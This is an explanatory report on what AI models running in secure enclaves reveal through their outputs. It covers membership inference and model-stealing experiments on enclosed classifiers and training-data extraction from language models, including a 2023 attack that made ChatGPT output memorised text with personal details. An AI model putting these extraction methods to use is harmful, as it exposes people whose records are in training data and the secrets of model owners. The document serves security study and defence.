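# What AI models running inside secure enclaves reveal through their outputs

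## What an enclave hides and what its outputs still carry

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones) cannot read it, so neither can the operator who runs the computer through them, usually a cloud provider. Confidential inference means running an AI model inside an enclave. This lets a hospital send patient notes to a model in someone else's data centre, or a developer place costly model weights there, without trusting the data centre's staff. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations already used the technology in production and another 57% were piloting or testing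 it.

The model's answers, however, must leave the enclave, and they depend on what it holds: the model's weights, the training data that shaped those weights, any hidden instructions from the developer, and the user's prompt. Someone who receives enough answers can sometimes work out one of these secrets, even when the hardware has no fault and the encryption is unbroken. Output-side leakage is information about a secret that a person can infer from what leaves an enclave that is working as designed.

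### Isolation, encryption and attestation

Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but data in use are harder to protect because a processor needs the plain values to compute with them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as the protection of data in use through computation in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). Under this definition, a TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use, or change the running code. These parties can include other applications on the host, the host operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the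 hardware.

The hardware hides data through access control and encryption. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a memory encryption engine that encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. An administrator who copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext. Administrators can normally watch a program run by using breakpoints, traces and performance counters. These tools do not work inside the enclave, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

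How much sits inside the boundary depends on the product. Intel's SGX encloses a single process. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, so developers do not have to adapt their software, but they must trust an entire guest operating system. NVIDIA's H100 extends the boundary to the graphics processor (GPU), where large models usually do most of their arithmetic.

Isolation alone would be of little use to a remote party, who cannot see which program is running in the enclave. Attestation provides a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code. In the consortium's outline, the remote party first opens a secure connection and sends a challenge, typically a fresh random number. The machine passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component, which collects evidence about the loaded software and signs it together with the challenge. The evidence consists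 largely of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software. The remote party checks the signature, compares the measurements with values it already trusts, and confirms that the reply contains its own challenge, since otherwise someone could replay an old statement.

The operator might pass the check with a genuine attestation and then steer the user's connection somewhere else. Designers prevent this by tying the connection's encryption key to the attested enclave. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), Knauth and colleagues did this in 2018 for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections.

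### One request, from prompt to answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to a confidential inference service. The model owner built the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The user wants to keep their prompt and the answer secret. The service provider hosts the computation and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers. The people whose records went into the training data are a fourth interested group. They send no prompts and check no attestations, and most will never know the service exists.

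Before the first request, the model's weights are stored encrypted in ordinary cloud storage. When the enclave starts, it copies them in and sends a key server an attestation containing a newly generated public key. The key server checks the attestation and sends back the decryption key for the weights, encrypted with that public key so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

The user's software then asks the enclave for an attestation of its own, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can decrypt it. Programs outside the enclave, under the provider's control, carry the ciphertext back and forth without being able to read it. (A provider can also choose a weaker arrangement in which it decrypts the prompt itself and forwards it to the enclave. The weights stay protected from the provider in that case, but the prompt does not.)

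On a CPU enclave, the whole computation happens behind one boundary. With a GPU there are usually two. The CPU enclave decrypts the data and encrypts them again to send to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own private memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted, so its protection depends on blocking access. They ran complete Llama 2 language models with SGX, TDX and the H100's confidential mode. On a single processor socket, SGX reduced performance by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 5.5 to 11%, while the H100's confidential mode cut throughput by 4 to 8%. These losses are small enough to make confidential inference practical, so what its answers reveal matters in practice.

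A model runs the same way inside an enclave as outside it. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the logit of token i, and the log-probability is the logarithm of that probability. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The enclave encrypts the answer and the user's software decrypts it. Some services return only the text, while others also return the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens and a few other likely tokens.

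The enclave shuts out the operator, and the user lawfully receives the output. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws a trust boundary here, between the caller and the service. Everything an outside caller learns crosses this boundary as tokens, log-probabilities, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) or delay. The output interface consists of these, the labels and scores that simpler models return, and the message sizes that anyone on the network can see. A caller with only this interface has black-box access. White-box access means being able to read the model's weights and internal values.

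One person can hold several of these roles. The hardware bars an operator from the enclave's memory, but the operator can still open a customer account, pay for queries and receive answers in plain text. The enclave removes the operator's white-box access but not the black-box access that the service sells to everybody.

### Why a correct answer can leak

Training turns a data set D into weights. The weights, the developer's hidden instructions and the prompt x together determine the probability of each possible answer y, written P(y | x, D) when the instructions are held fixed. Suppose a second data set D′ differs from D by a single medical record. If P(y | x, D) and P(y | x, D′) are the same for every prompt, the text of the answers carries no information about that record. If they differ for some prompt, a caller who sends that prompt can do better than chance at telling which data set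 the model was trained on. This reasoning does not depend on whether the memory is encrypted. It also applies to two candidate sets of weights or two versions of the hidden instructions.

A caller can guess more accurately whether a record was in the training data when the record makes a larger difference to the model's answers. Suppose the model answers yes to a yes-or-no prompt 60% of the time if the record was in the training data and 50% of the time if it was not. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the best guess from one answer is right 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Over 400 independent answers, the expected number of yeses is 240 in one case and 200 in the other, so a caller who guesses that the record was included when the count is above 220 will be right about 98% of the time. If the service also returns log-probabilities, the caller can read the 60%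 or 50% directly from a single query.

The example makes the attack easier than it would be in practice in two ways. Real attackers do not know the two percentages in advance and have to estimate them, often by training their own models. Training also involves chance, so a single data set can produce many slightly different models. Repeating a query removes the randomness of sampling but not the randomness of training. When the two families of possible models overlap heavily, some doubt remains however many queries the attacker sends. Memory protection does not shrink the differences between models, but experiments are needed to tell whether those differences are large enough to exploit in real models.

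If anything, the enclave's guarantees help the attacker a little. Code integrity means that nobody has tampered with the computation, and attestation lets any caller who can check it confirm which program produced the answers. This is useful to an attacker who wants to copy the model, because it shows that the operator has not quietly swapped in a cheaper one.

Privacy specialists separate input privacy, which keeps the data that enter a computation from those who run it, from output privacy, which limits what the result reveals about those data. Suppose an enclave computes the average salary of ten employees, 40,000, and publishes it. An eleventh person joins and the enclave publishes a new average of 41,000. Anyone can now work out that the newcomer earns 51,000 (eleven times 41,000, less ten times 40,000), although no one outside the enclave ever saw a salary. The UK's data protection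 regulator, the ICO, says in *Trusted execution environments* that enclaves provide input privacy but no output privacy, unless the code inside performs some computation that provides it. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can shift the distribution of the output, is one such computation.

Training inside an enclave can also leak data through its output, the finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that in confidential training this model is the only thing that discloses anything about the training data. The survey cites a large literature on getting models to reveal their training data and on membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training set. It leaves open what kind of attestation could give meaningful assurance to a person who contributes one record.

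*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that tries to check the output itself. A chain of attestations certifies that a particular model produced a particular answer from particular committed inputs. Correct computation doesn't guarantee a harmless result, so the design adds a further attestation, in which a second language model judges whether the answer leaks sensitive inputs. The signature on this verdict certifies which model gave it and on which answer, but the verdict can still be wrong.

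### How much an answer could carry

The size of a model's vocabulary and the length of its answer limit how much the text can leak. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and gives a 500-token answer. Since 131,072 is 2 to the power of 17, each token can carry at most 17 bits, and the whole answer at most 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits, a little over a kilobyte. The answer cannot carry more information about the secret than it carries in total, so I(S; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ 8,500 bits, where S is the secret and Y is the answer.

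The 8,500 bits are an upper limit on what the answer can leak, not an estimate. Ordinary prose is predictable, so it uses a small part of them, and most of what it conveys concerns the subject of the question. An answer that would have been identical whatever the secret was leaks nothing about it, however long the answer is. The limit is the same whether the model runs in an enclave or on an unprotected server, because it is set by the vocabulary and the length of the answer.

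A model's weights are far too large to leak through a single answer, but smaller secrets fit easily. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, come to about 1.1 trillion bits. A caller would need at least 130 million answers of 500 tokens each to receive an exact copy, even if the answers carried nothing else. A nine-digit identity number needs only about 30 bits, and whether a patient's record was in the training data needs one. Log-probabilities raise the limit. Returning five per token, at 32 bits each, would add as many as 80,000 bits to a 500-token answer.

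### What the field's own documents promise

The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make access by a platform's owner or operator to the data and code inside a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack". Its threat model covers attacks on the host's software, on the attestation and transport protocols and on the cryptography, along with basic physical attacks and crude tampering in the supply chain. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, compromise of the chips during manufacture, and attacks that merely stop the service. It also assumes that there are no exploitable side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as timing or power use. That assumption sometimes fails. *TrEEStealer* (2026) reports reconstructing decision trees from commercial SGX and SEV enclaves by combining side channels with a small number of queries. The consortium does not list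 what a legitimate recipient can infer from a correct result as either in scope or out of scope.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further. They write that the model owner wants the weights and architecture kept confidential without having to trust the other two parties, one of which is the user. They also want defences against attempts to reverse-engineer and extract them from the deployed model. Their account of the risks covers flaws in the enclave and in the accelerator, compromised suppliers, broken cryptography, intercepted traffic, badly guarded keys and tampered builds. It does not include extraction by querying the model, so the requirement to defend against extraction has no matching threat in the list. They say the list is not a comprehensive security review, so the omission need not mean that they thought the risk was small.

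Their advice on auditing has the same problem. They recommend that all parties be able to inspect the enclave program and satisfy themselves that it does not send decrypted weights out through its communication channel. An auditor can confirm that no line of code copies the weights to the network, but the program must still send its answers, which are a function of the weights.

Zhou and colleagues partly explain such gaps. Researchers who study cryptographic inference assume a curious provider, while those who study model stealing assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim. The two groups rarely state their assumptions within one model of the service. Work that tries to join the two subjects does list both kinds of threat. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) surveys attacks including membership inference and model stealing, in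 which a caller collects many predictions and either solves for the parameters or trains a substitute.

Defenders of confidential computing can fairly reply that preventing output leakage is not its purpose, so the leakage is not a defect in it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the technology as directed at threats external to the workload, and here the model is the workload. Forough and colleagues likewise name the malicious infrastructure operator as the adversary that confidential computing exists to defeat, and they list what happens after data leave the trust boundary among the problems it does not solve.

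The reply is right about the hardware, but it is less convincing as a defence of some claims people make for services built on it. The same 2026 document describes "clean rooms", in which competitors pool data for joint analysis or to train a model, with cryptographic assurances that "no data can be exfiltrated". This may be true if it means only that nobody can copy the raw records out by an unapproved route. But the competitors pool their data to get a result, and a trained model can reveal records from its training data. A company that took the assurance to cover such leaks would be relying on protection that the enclave does not provide. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is more guarded, and concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

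### When results from ordinary services carry over

Much of the evidence on leakage through model outputs comes from ordinary services or models on researchers' own machines, without enclaves. Such a result carries over to confidential inference if the attacker used only the output interface and the enclave-hosted service exposes the same interface. Given the same weights, settings and prompts, the enclave computes the same distribution of answers, apart from small numerical differences between types of hardware, so the attacker can follow the same procedure. Chrapek and colleagues warn in passing that if someone stole health records and trained a model on them, public queries to that model might reconstruct names, addresses and medical histories. They offer this as a reason to guard the records with an enclave, but the same queries would work on a model that its owner had trained lawfully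 and placed inside an enclave.

Whether a finding carries over to a model in an enclave depends on the access the attack itself required. Researchers often hold the weights of the model they attack so they can check whether the attack succeeded. The finding still carries over if they used the weights only for that check, but not if the attack read gradients or internal activations, which the enclave withholds from both the operator and the caller.

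The second condition fails more often than one might expect. An attack that needs log-probabilities won't work against a service that returns only text, and one that needs millions of queries may exceed the limit on each account. These restrictions come from the design of the interface, and an ordinary service could impose them just as easily. Findings about timing need to be tested again inside enclaves, because enclaves change the timing. Chrapek and colleagues had to exclude about 0.64% of their per-token measurements as outliers, which they attributed to the variability of memory encryption.

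An enclave may make extraction attempts harder to detect. A provider that can read its customers' queries can look for the repetitive patterns of such an attempt and close the account. End-to-end encryption prevents the provider from reading the queries, and the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that the strictest deployments also restrict logging and telemetry to reduce leaks. An attack that an ordinary provider would have noticed in its logs can therefore run for longer, unless the attested code contains its own detector.

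## Membership inference against classifiers run wholly inside an enclave

A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example by deciding which of ten kinds of object a photograph shows. Researchers have attacked the same small image classifiers with none, part and all of the model inside an enclave, so their results help separate what the hardware hides from what the answers still reveal. To attack the training data, they used membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

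### Why models are surer of their training records

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss on the training records. The usual loss for a single record is −ln p, where p, the model's confidence, is the probability it gives the correct category. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a confidence of 0.30 gives 1.20. Training lowers the loss on other records only as far as they resemble the training records. A model with many weights and few training records can fit the accidental details of individual records, so it tends to be more confident about those records than about new ones of the same kind.

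In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that every record the model classifies with confidence above a threshold was in the training set. In an invented example, a model gives the correct category a confidence of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72 on five members, and 0.96, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30 on five non-members. With a threshold of 0.88, the attacker correctly identifies four of the five members and mistakes one non-member, the record at 0.96, for a member. Eight of the ten guesses are right. Random guessing would get five right on average, so the baseline is 50% when there are equal numbers of members and non-members.

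A real attacker doesn't know where to put the threshold. Attackers usually solve this by training a shadow model, a stand-in for the victim model, on their own similar data. They know which records they trained the shadow model on, so they can use its confidences to train a second, much simpler classifier to tell members from non-members. They then apply this classifier to the victim model's confidences.

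Some services return only the predicted category, or label, but the attacker can still check whether it is right. In the example, suppose the model labels every record correctly except the non-member at 0.30. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the label is right gets all five members and one non-member right, or six out of ten. In general, this attack is right with probability 1/2 + (a_train − a_test)/2, where a_train is the model's accuracy on its training records and a_test its accuracy on new ones. It needs one query per record. An attacker with more queries can add increasing noise to the record and see how much it takes to change the label. It often takes more when the model has fitted the record closely.

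### None, part or all of the model enclosed

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) studied models that run on the user's own phone or computer in *No Privacy Left Outside*, presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In this setting, the device's owner is both operator and caller. An enclave could hold the whole model, but it would be slow. On a desktop computer with SGX, a fully enclosed model processed between 1.6 and 7.7 images a second, compared with between 103 and 495 on an unprotected graphics card. (Chrapek and colleagues measured much smaller losses for language models because they compared the same processor or GPU with its confidential mode on and off.) Designers had therefore proposed enclosing only the most sensitive part of a model and leaving the rest on the graphics card.

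Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes on three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each with four data sets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain photographs of objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces, which the models classified by race. Two further classifiers gave broadly similar results. The attacker starts from a public model of the same design, copies in any weights the scheme leaves exposed, and trains the result on the victim's outputs, using fewer than 1% as many examples as the victim's training set contains. This produces a surrogate, a copy of the victim that the attacker can inspect. The measure of model stealing is how accurately the surrogate classifies new images. For membership inference, the attacker applies the confidence attack to the surrogate, hoping that it, like the victim, is more confident about the victim's training records.

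The table gives the plain average of the twelve combinations of model and data set, worked out from the individual results.

| What the enclave holds | Membership guesses that are right | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 67.0% | 78.8% |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 62.3% | 76.0% |
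| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 58.0% | 73.1% |
| The non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 69.8% | 78.2% |
| The whole model, returning labels only | 50.0% | 24.3% |

Partial enclosure did little to prevent model stealing. In all these schemes, the developer trains the model before dividing it, so the private data have already altered weights throughout the model. ShadowNet disguises the weights, but the attacker restored more than 95% of them to their original positions by comparing them with a public model's weights. Enclosing more of the model helps, but to reduce stealing to the level seen with full enclosure, the four adjustable schemes had to run an average of 82% to 95% of the computation inside the enclave, which gives up most of the speed they were meant to preserve.

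Running the whole model inside an enclave cut the stolen copy's accuracy from 84.2% to 24.3%, which is the best evidence here of what an enclave achieves. Without an enclave, the device's owner can copy the model directly instead of rebuilding it from its answers, which usually takes tens of thousands of queries, according to Zhang and colleagues. The 24.3% figure depends partly on the small number of queries they allowed, so an attacker who made many more could do better.

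Full enclosure is the best case for privacy because a caller facing a partly enclosed model sees the same answers plus some of the weights. That caller can ignore the weights, and so can infer at least as much as a caller who sees only the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat full enclosure with label-only answers as the upper limit of the protection these schemes can offer, and they state that they do not try to remove the leakage through the labels.

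### What the 50% result measures

The membership score of 50.0% reflects the particular attack used and does not by itself show that the enclave gives perfect protection. With the whole model enclosed, the attacker starts with a public model as the surrogate and trains it only on their own images, labelled by the victim model. The attacker has no access to the victim's training records or to any weights shaped by them, and the researchers call the result comparable to a random guess. The score is exactly 50.00% in all twelve cases, the same score an attack would get by giving every record the same answer.

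The attacker doesn't need a surrogate, because they can send the record to the victim model and guess that it was in the training set if the model labels it correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not run this attack, but the accuracy figures they report determine how well it would do. AlexNet on CIFAR-100 classified 99.99% of its training images correctly and 47.91% of new ones, so the attack would be right 76% of the time. The researchers' own attack, which used the same model's confidences, was right 78% of the time. Across the twelve cases, the label-only attack would average 61%, ranging from 54% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 76% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the record's correct label, as someone checking a particular person's record often would.

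With no enclave, the attacker had the entire model but used only its confidence scores to reach 69.6%. The same attack would work equally well against an enclave that held the whole model and returned those scores. A separate attack that used gradients averaged about 71%. Gradients measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and nobody can compute them without the weights.

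Across these models, the attacker is right about 71% of the time with gradients, 70% with confidences and 61% with labels. Isolation alone hides only the gradients, which lowers the attacker's accuracy by between one and two percentage points. Most of the reduction comes from also withholding the confidences. This comparison is rough, since gradients did worse than confidences in a few cases and a better white-box attack might widen the difference between the two.

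The enclave still helps hide the confidences. All 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked showed only labels, but the owner of an unprotected phone can read the confidences from memory. Running the classifier inside an enclave blocks that access, so showing only labels does hide the confidences from the owner. Customers of a cloud service never had access to its memory, so they lose the confidences only if the service stops returning them.

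The attacks on the fully enclosed model needed only information that an enclave would expose. The researchers appear to have run them in ordinary software, giving the attacker only what each setup would reveal, and to have used real SGX hardware to measure speed.

### Dividing the model before training it

The same group proposed its own scheme, TEESlice, which reverses the usual order. The developer takes a public model as a backbone, attaches small layers called slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. The backbone can therefore run on the exposed graphics card while the slices stay in the enclave. During training, the method repeatedly removes the least important slices as long as the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

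The data passing between the two parts also need protection, because someone who watched enough of them could reconstruct the slices. Before sending a number h to the graphics card, the enclave adds a random number r and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p. The card applies its layer g to the result, and the enclave subtracts g(r), which it computed beforehand. Suppose the layer multiplies by 3, h is 20 and r is 200. The card receives 220 and returns 660, and the enclave subtracts 600 to get the correct answer, 60. What the card receives reveals nothing about h as long as the enclave never reuses r.

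On the twelve cases, TEESlice matched the 50% membership score of full enclosure, and the stolen model reached 29.1% accuracy, slightly above the 24.3% for full enclosure. On average, about 5% of the computation took place in the enclave, and the system classified between 41 and 86 images a second. This is a good result for providing the protection of full enclosure with much less computation inside the enclave. TEESlice is still open to the attacks that full enclosure allows, because the caller receives the same kind of answers.

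Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, extended the work to five classifiers and twenty cases, with similar results, and adapted the scheme to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers are harder to divide because their attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the enclave masks both, the card computes (x + r)(y + s) = xy + xs + ry + rs, and the enclave can work out only rs in advance. Removing xs and ry would take as much computation as doing the multiplication inside the enclave. The researchers therefore replaced some attention steps with a linear approximation.

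The evidence on language models is thinner than the abstract suggests. The test under the heading of large language models used vision transformers, which classify images. It measured accuracy and the enclave's share of the computation, which fell to about 0.09%, and included no attacks. The one attack on a language model was model stealing against BART, a fairly small model from 2019, on three tasks that each offer a choice of two answers. The stolen copy averaged 81.5% accuracy with no enclave, 56.1% with full enclosure and 55.5% with TEESlice. Li and colleagues left out membership inference on the ground that their way of dividing the model leaks no additional membership information. That is a reasonable claim about the division, but it leaves open how much BART's answers reveal about its training data. (Membership tests on much larger language models raise further difficulties, which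 come up later with planted records.)

Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs with built-in enclaves, such as the H100, may be able to enclose an entire model. They argue that partitioning a model remains useful because such hardware is scarce and expensive. In June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, while an ordinary high-end graphics card cost less than $2,000. A provider with the newer hardware no longer has to expose the weights that let attackers defeat the earlier schemes, so attackers are left with the model's answers.

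### Attacks on gradients and attacks on outputs

In 2024, Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues measured the two routes separately on a much weaker machine, a Raspberry Pi 3B+ hobbyist computer, in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*. They used TrustZone, the enclave technology built into many Arm processors. The enclave's operating system allows a program only 16 megabytes of memory, so the researchers broke each large layer into pieces and ran them in turn. They enclosed the last three layers, which are the most useful to an attacker who computes gradients, and found that enclosing more didn't help further. Their system returns the full list of confidences to the caller.

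Running a classifier inside an enclave can't affect an attack that uses only the classifier's output confidences, so Yang and colleagues added a second defence based on quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal, with a scale factor for converting it back. Developers normally choose the scale factor that changes the model's output least. For the last layer, Yang and colleagues instead chose the one that minimised the change in output plus a penalty proportional to the success of a membership attack that the defender simulates. The resulting rounding errors tend to blur the difference between members and non-members.

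The table shows how often the attacks were right on CIFAR-100. The attack on outputs uses a shadow model with the same design as the victim model.

| Model | Gradients, no enclave | Gradients, last three layers enclosed | Outputs, original model | Outputs, quantised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.0% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 69.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.9% | 66.9% | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 85.0% | 49.7% | 94.4% | 88.9% |

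ResNet-20 is the clearest case. Enclosing three layers made the attack on gradients no better than guessing. The attack on outputs was more accurate from the start and still succeeded 88.9% of the time after quantisation, so an attacker who lost access to the gradients would switch to the outputs.

In their summary, Yang and colleagues report larger reductions in the accuracy of the attack on outputs, of 18.5 percentage points for AlexNet, 13.4 for VGG-16 and 29.6 for ResNet-20. These figures compare an attacker who knows the victim's design with one who has to use a different design because the system also encrypts the file that describes the model. If the attacker guesses the ResNet-20 design correctly, only 5.5 of the 29.6 points remain, and these come from quantisation. The design may not stay hidden for long. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can infer it, or an equivalent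 one, from public information such as the model's answers, and there are few popular designs to try. The shadow models also seem to have been unquantised, so an attacker who knew about the defence might recover some of the lost accuracy by quantising theirs in the same way.

Even so, quantisation reduced leakage that the enclave could not prevent, though it also lowered the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. It would work just as well without an enclave, since it changes the weights the model uses to compute its answers. By contrast, returning labels instead of confidences needs an enclave to enforce it when the attacker holds the device.

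Both sets of experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly concern small models that had fitted their training data very closely. ResNet-20 is 1.1 megabytes, and the models that Zhang and colleagues used for membership inference classified nearly all their training images correctly. A model with more training data for its size would usually show a smaller gap and leak less. The averages can also hide a few unusual records that an attacker is nearly certain about, so later work reports error rates as well as accuracy.

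Checking whether the model labels a record correctly works as a simple attack because a model is more often right about records it was trained on than about other records. Running the model in an enclave and returning only labels doesn't change that. To weaken the attack, the developer has to narrow this accuracy gap during training, for example by limiting how closely the model may fit any one record.

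## Training text recovered by querying language models

A language model sometimes outputs passages from its training data, which can tell an attacker something new. A classifier returns only labels or scores, so an attacker must already have a record to test whether it was in the training set. A passage is memorised when the model's weights hold enough information to reproduce it, and training-data extraction means getting the model to output that passage.

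None of the experiments described here used an enclave. In some, researchers queried commercial services as ordinary customers. In others, they downloaded open-weight models, which gave them white-box access that an enclave would prevent.

### Why models memorise

Language models train on the same −ln p loss as classifiers, applied to each token. A model can predict much of ordinary text from grammar and widely repeated facts, but not a phone number in an email signature. If it hasn't stored the number, it can do little better than give each digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of about 2.3 per digit. Storing the number brings the loss close to zero, so training pushes the weights toward storing it each time it appears.

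Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, examined how repetition and model size affect extraction from Pythia, a family of open-weight research models. Phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data were easier to extract. To study size, they took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which contains the correspondence of a bankrupt American energy company and was part of Pythia's training data. They gave each version of the model the first 50 tokens of each email and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 exactly. It matched for 0.76% of the emails with the 1-billion-parameter version, 1.3% with the 2.8-billion version and 3.07% with the 12-billion version.

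Text also repeats in training because developers often pass over the same data several times. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that more passes made more of the data extractable. The paper also estimated that verbatim training text takes up about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

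### Telling memorised text from chance matches

Any model that writes good English will sometimes produce five or six words in a row that also appear in a particular book. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before calling it extraction. Nasr and colleagues chose this length after comparing the largest public training sets with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

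Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extractable if a model, given one stretch of text, has a probability of at least 0.001 of continuing with exactly the next 50 tokens. To reach this threshold, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. They tested this standard on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage in the novel had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

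Without such a control, a study can count fluent writing as memorized text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes this criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 (trained them further on a small data set) and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. The study counted any run of five words that matched the book and pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, producing about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Its prompts also included detailed summaries that often repeated the excerpts' wording. The study removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper argues that the summaries could still give away some of the text.

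Cooper accepts that the study also found genuine matches hundreds of words long, so the dispute is about how much the models had memorised. Cooper co-authored every other study discussed in this section. The 50-token standard is widely used, but most of the evidence here comes from research teams that share members.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's paid interface. They received only text, with no log-probabilities and no access to the weights. They first gave the model short random fragments and asked it to continue. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% were part of a 50-token sequence that matched known web text. They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model drop its chatbot style and write text resembling web pages. This raised the share of matching tokens about 150-fold.

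OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers checked the output against a substitute, a nine-terabyte corpus they assembled from four large public data sets. A sorted index let them look up any string quickly. An output counted as extracted if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that appeared verbatim in the corpus. This check misses any training text that is absent from the corpus. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the corpus contained only 70.

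Queries costing $200 recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, the longest over 4,000 characters. A statistical extrapolation suggested that a larger budget would yield at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. Of 15,000 outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Among the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real information. An attacker without a reference corpus could therefore have assumed such details were real and usually been right.

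The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw but do not describe what the company changed.

Memorised passages stay in the weights after a developer blocks a particular kind of prompt. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and prompted the chat model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, completed 75%. A developer who ran only this standard test on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

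The attack needed only text answers, so it would have worked just as well if OpenAI had run the same model in an enclave.

### One sample and many samples

Most services sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. If a passage appears in one sample with probability p, the chance that it is missing from n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%.

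If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a memorised passage in each sample, a test that draws a single sample would find the passage only once in a thousand times. For 10,000 such passages, one sample per passage would reveal about 10 of them, while 1,000 samples per passage would reveal about 6,300. An attacker who wants a phone number doesn't need it to appear every time, especially if they can check elsewhere which answer is right.

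Developers usually test their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This can miss passages that ordinary sampling would often produce. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the model ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, then ranked it second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at that point and never returned to the passage. With ordinary sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a caller would need about six attempts on average to get it.

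Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the Enron emails from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and unlimited sampling raised the rate to 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. With so many samples, some matches might be due to chance, so the researchers also tested the smaller model on emails outside its training data. Given 500,000 queries per email, it had at least a 90% chance of reproducing 4.4% of the training emails but only 0.3% of the others.

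Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk when callers can make only a few queries. To be 99.9% sure of extracting each passage, a caller using ordinary sampling needed more than 169 queries per passage to match greedy decoding's extraction rate.

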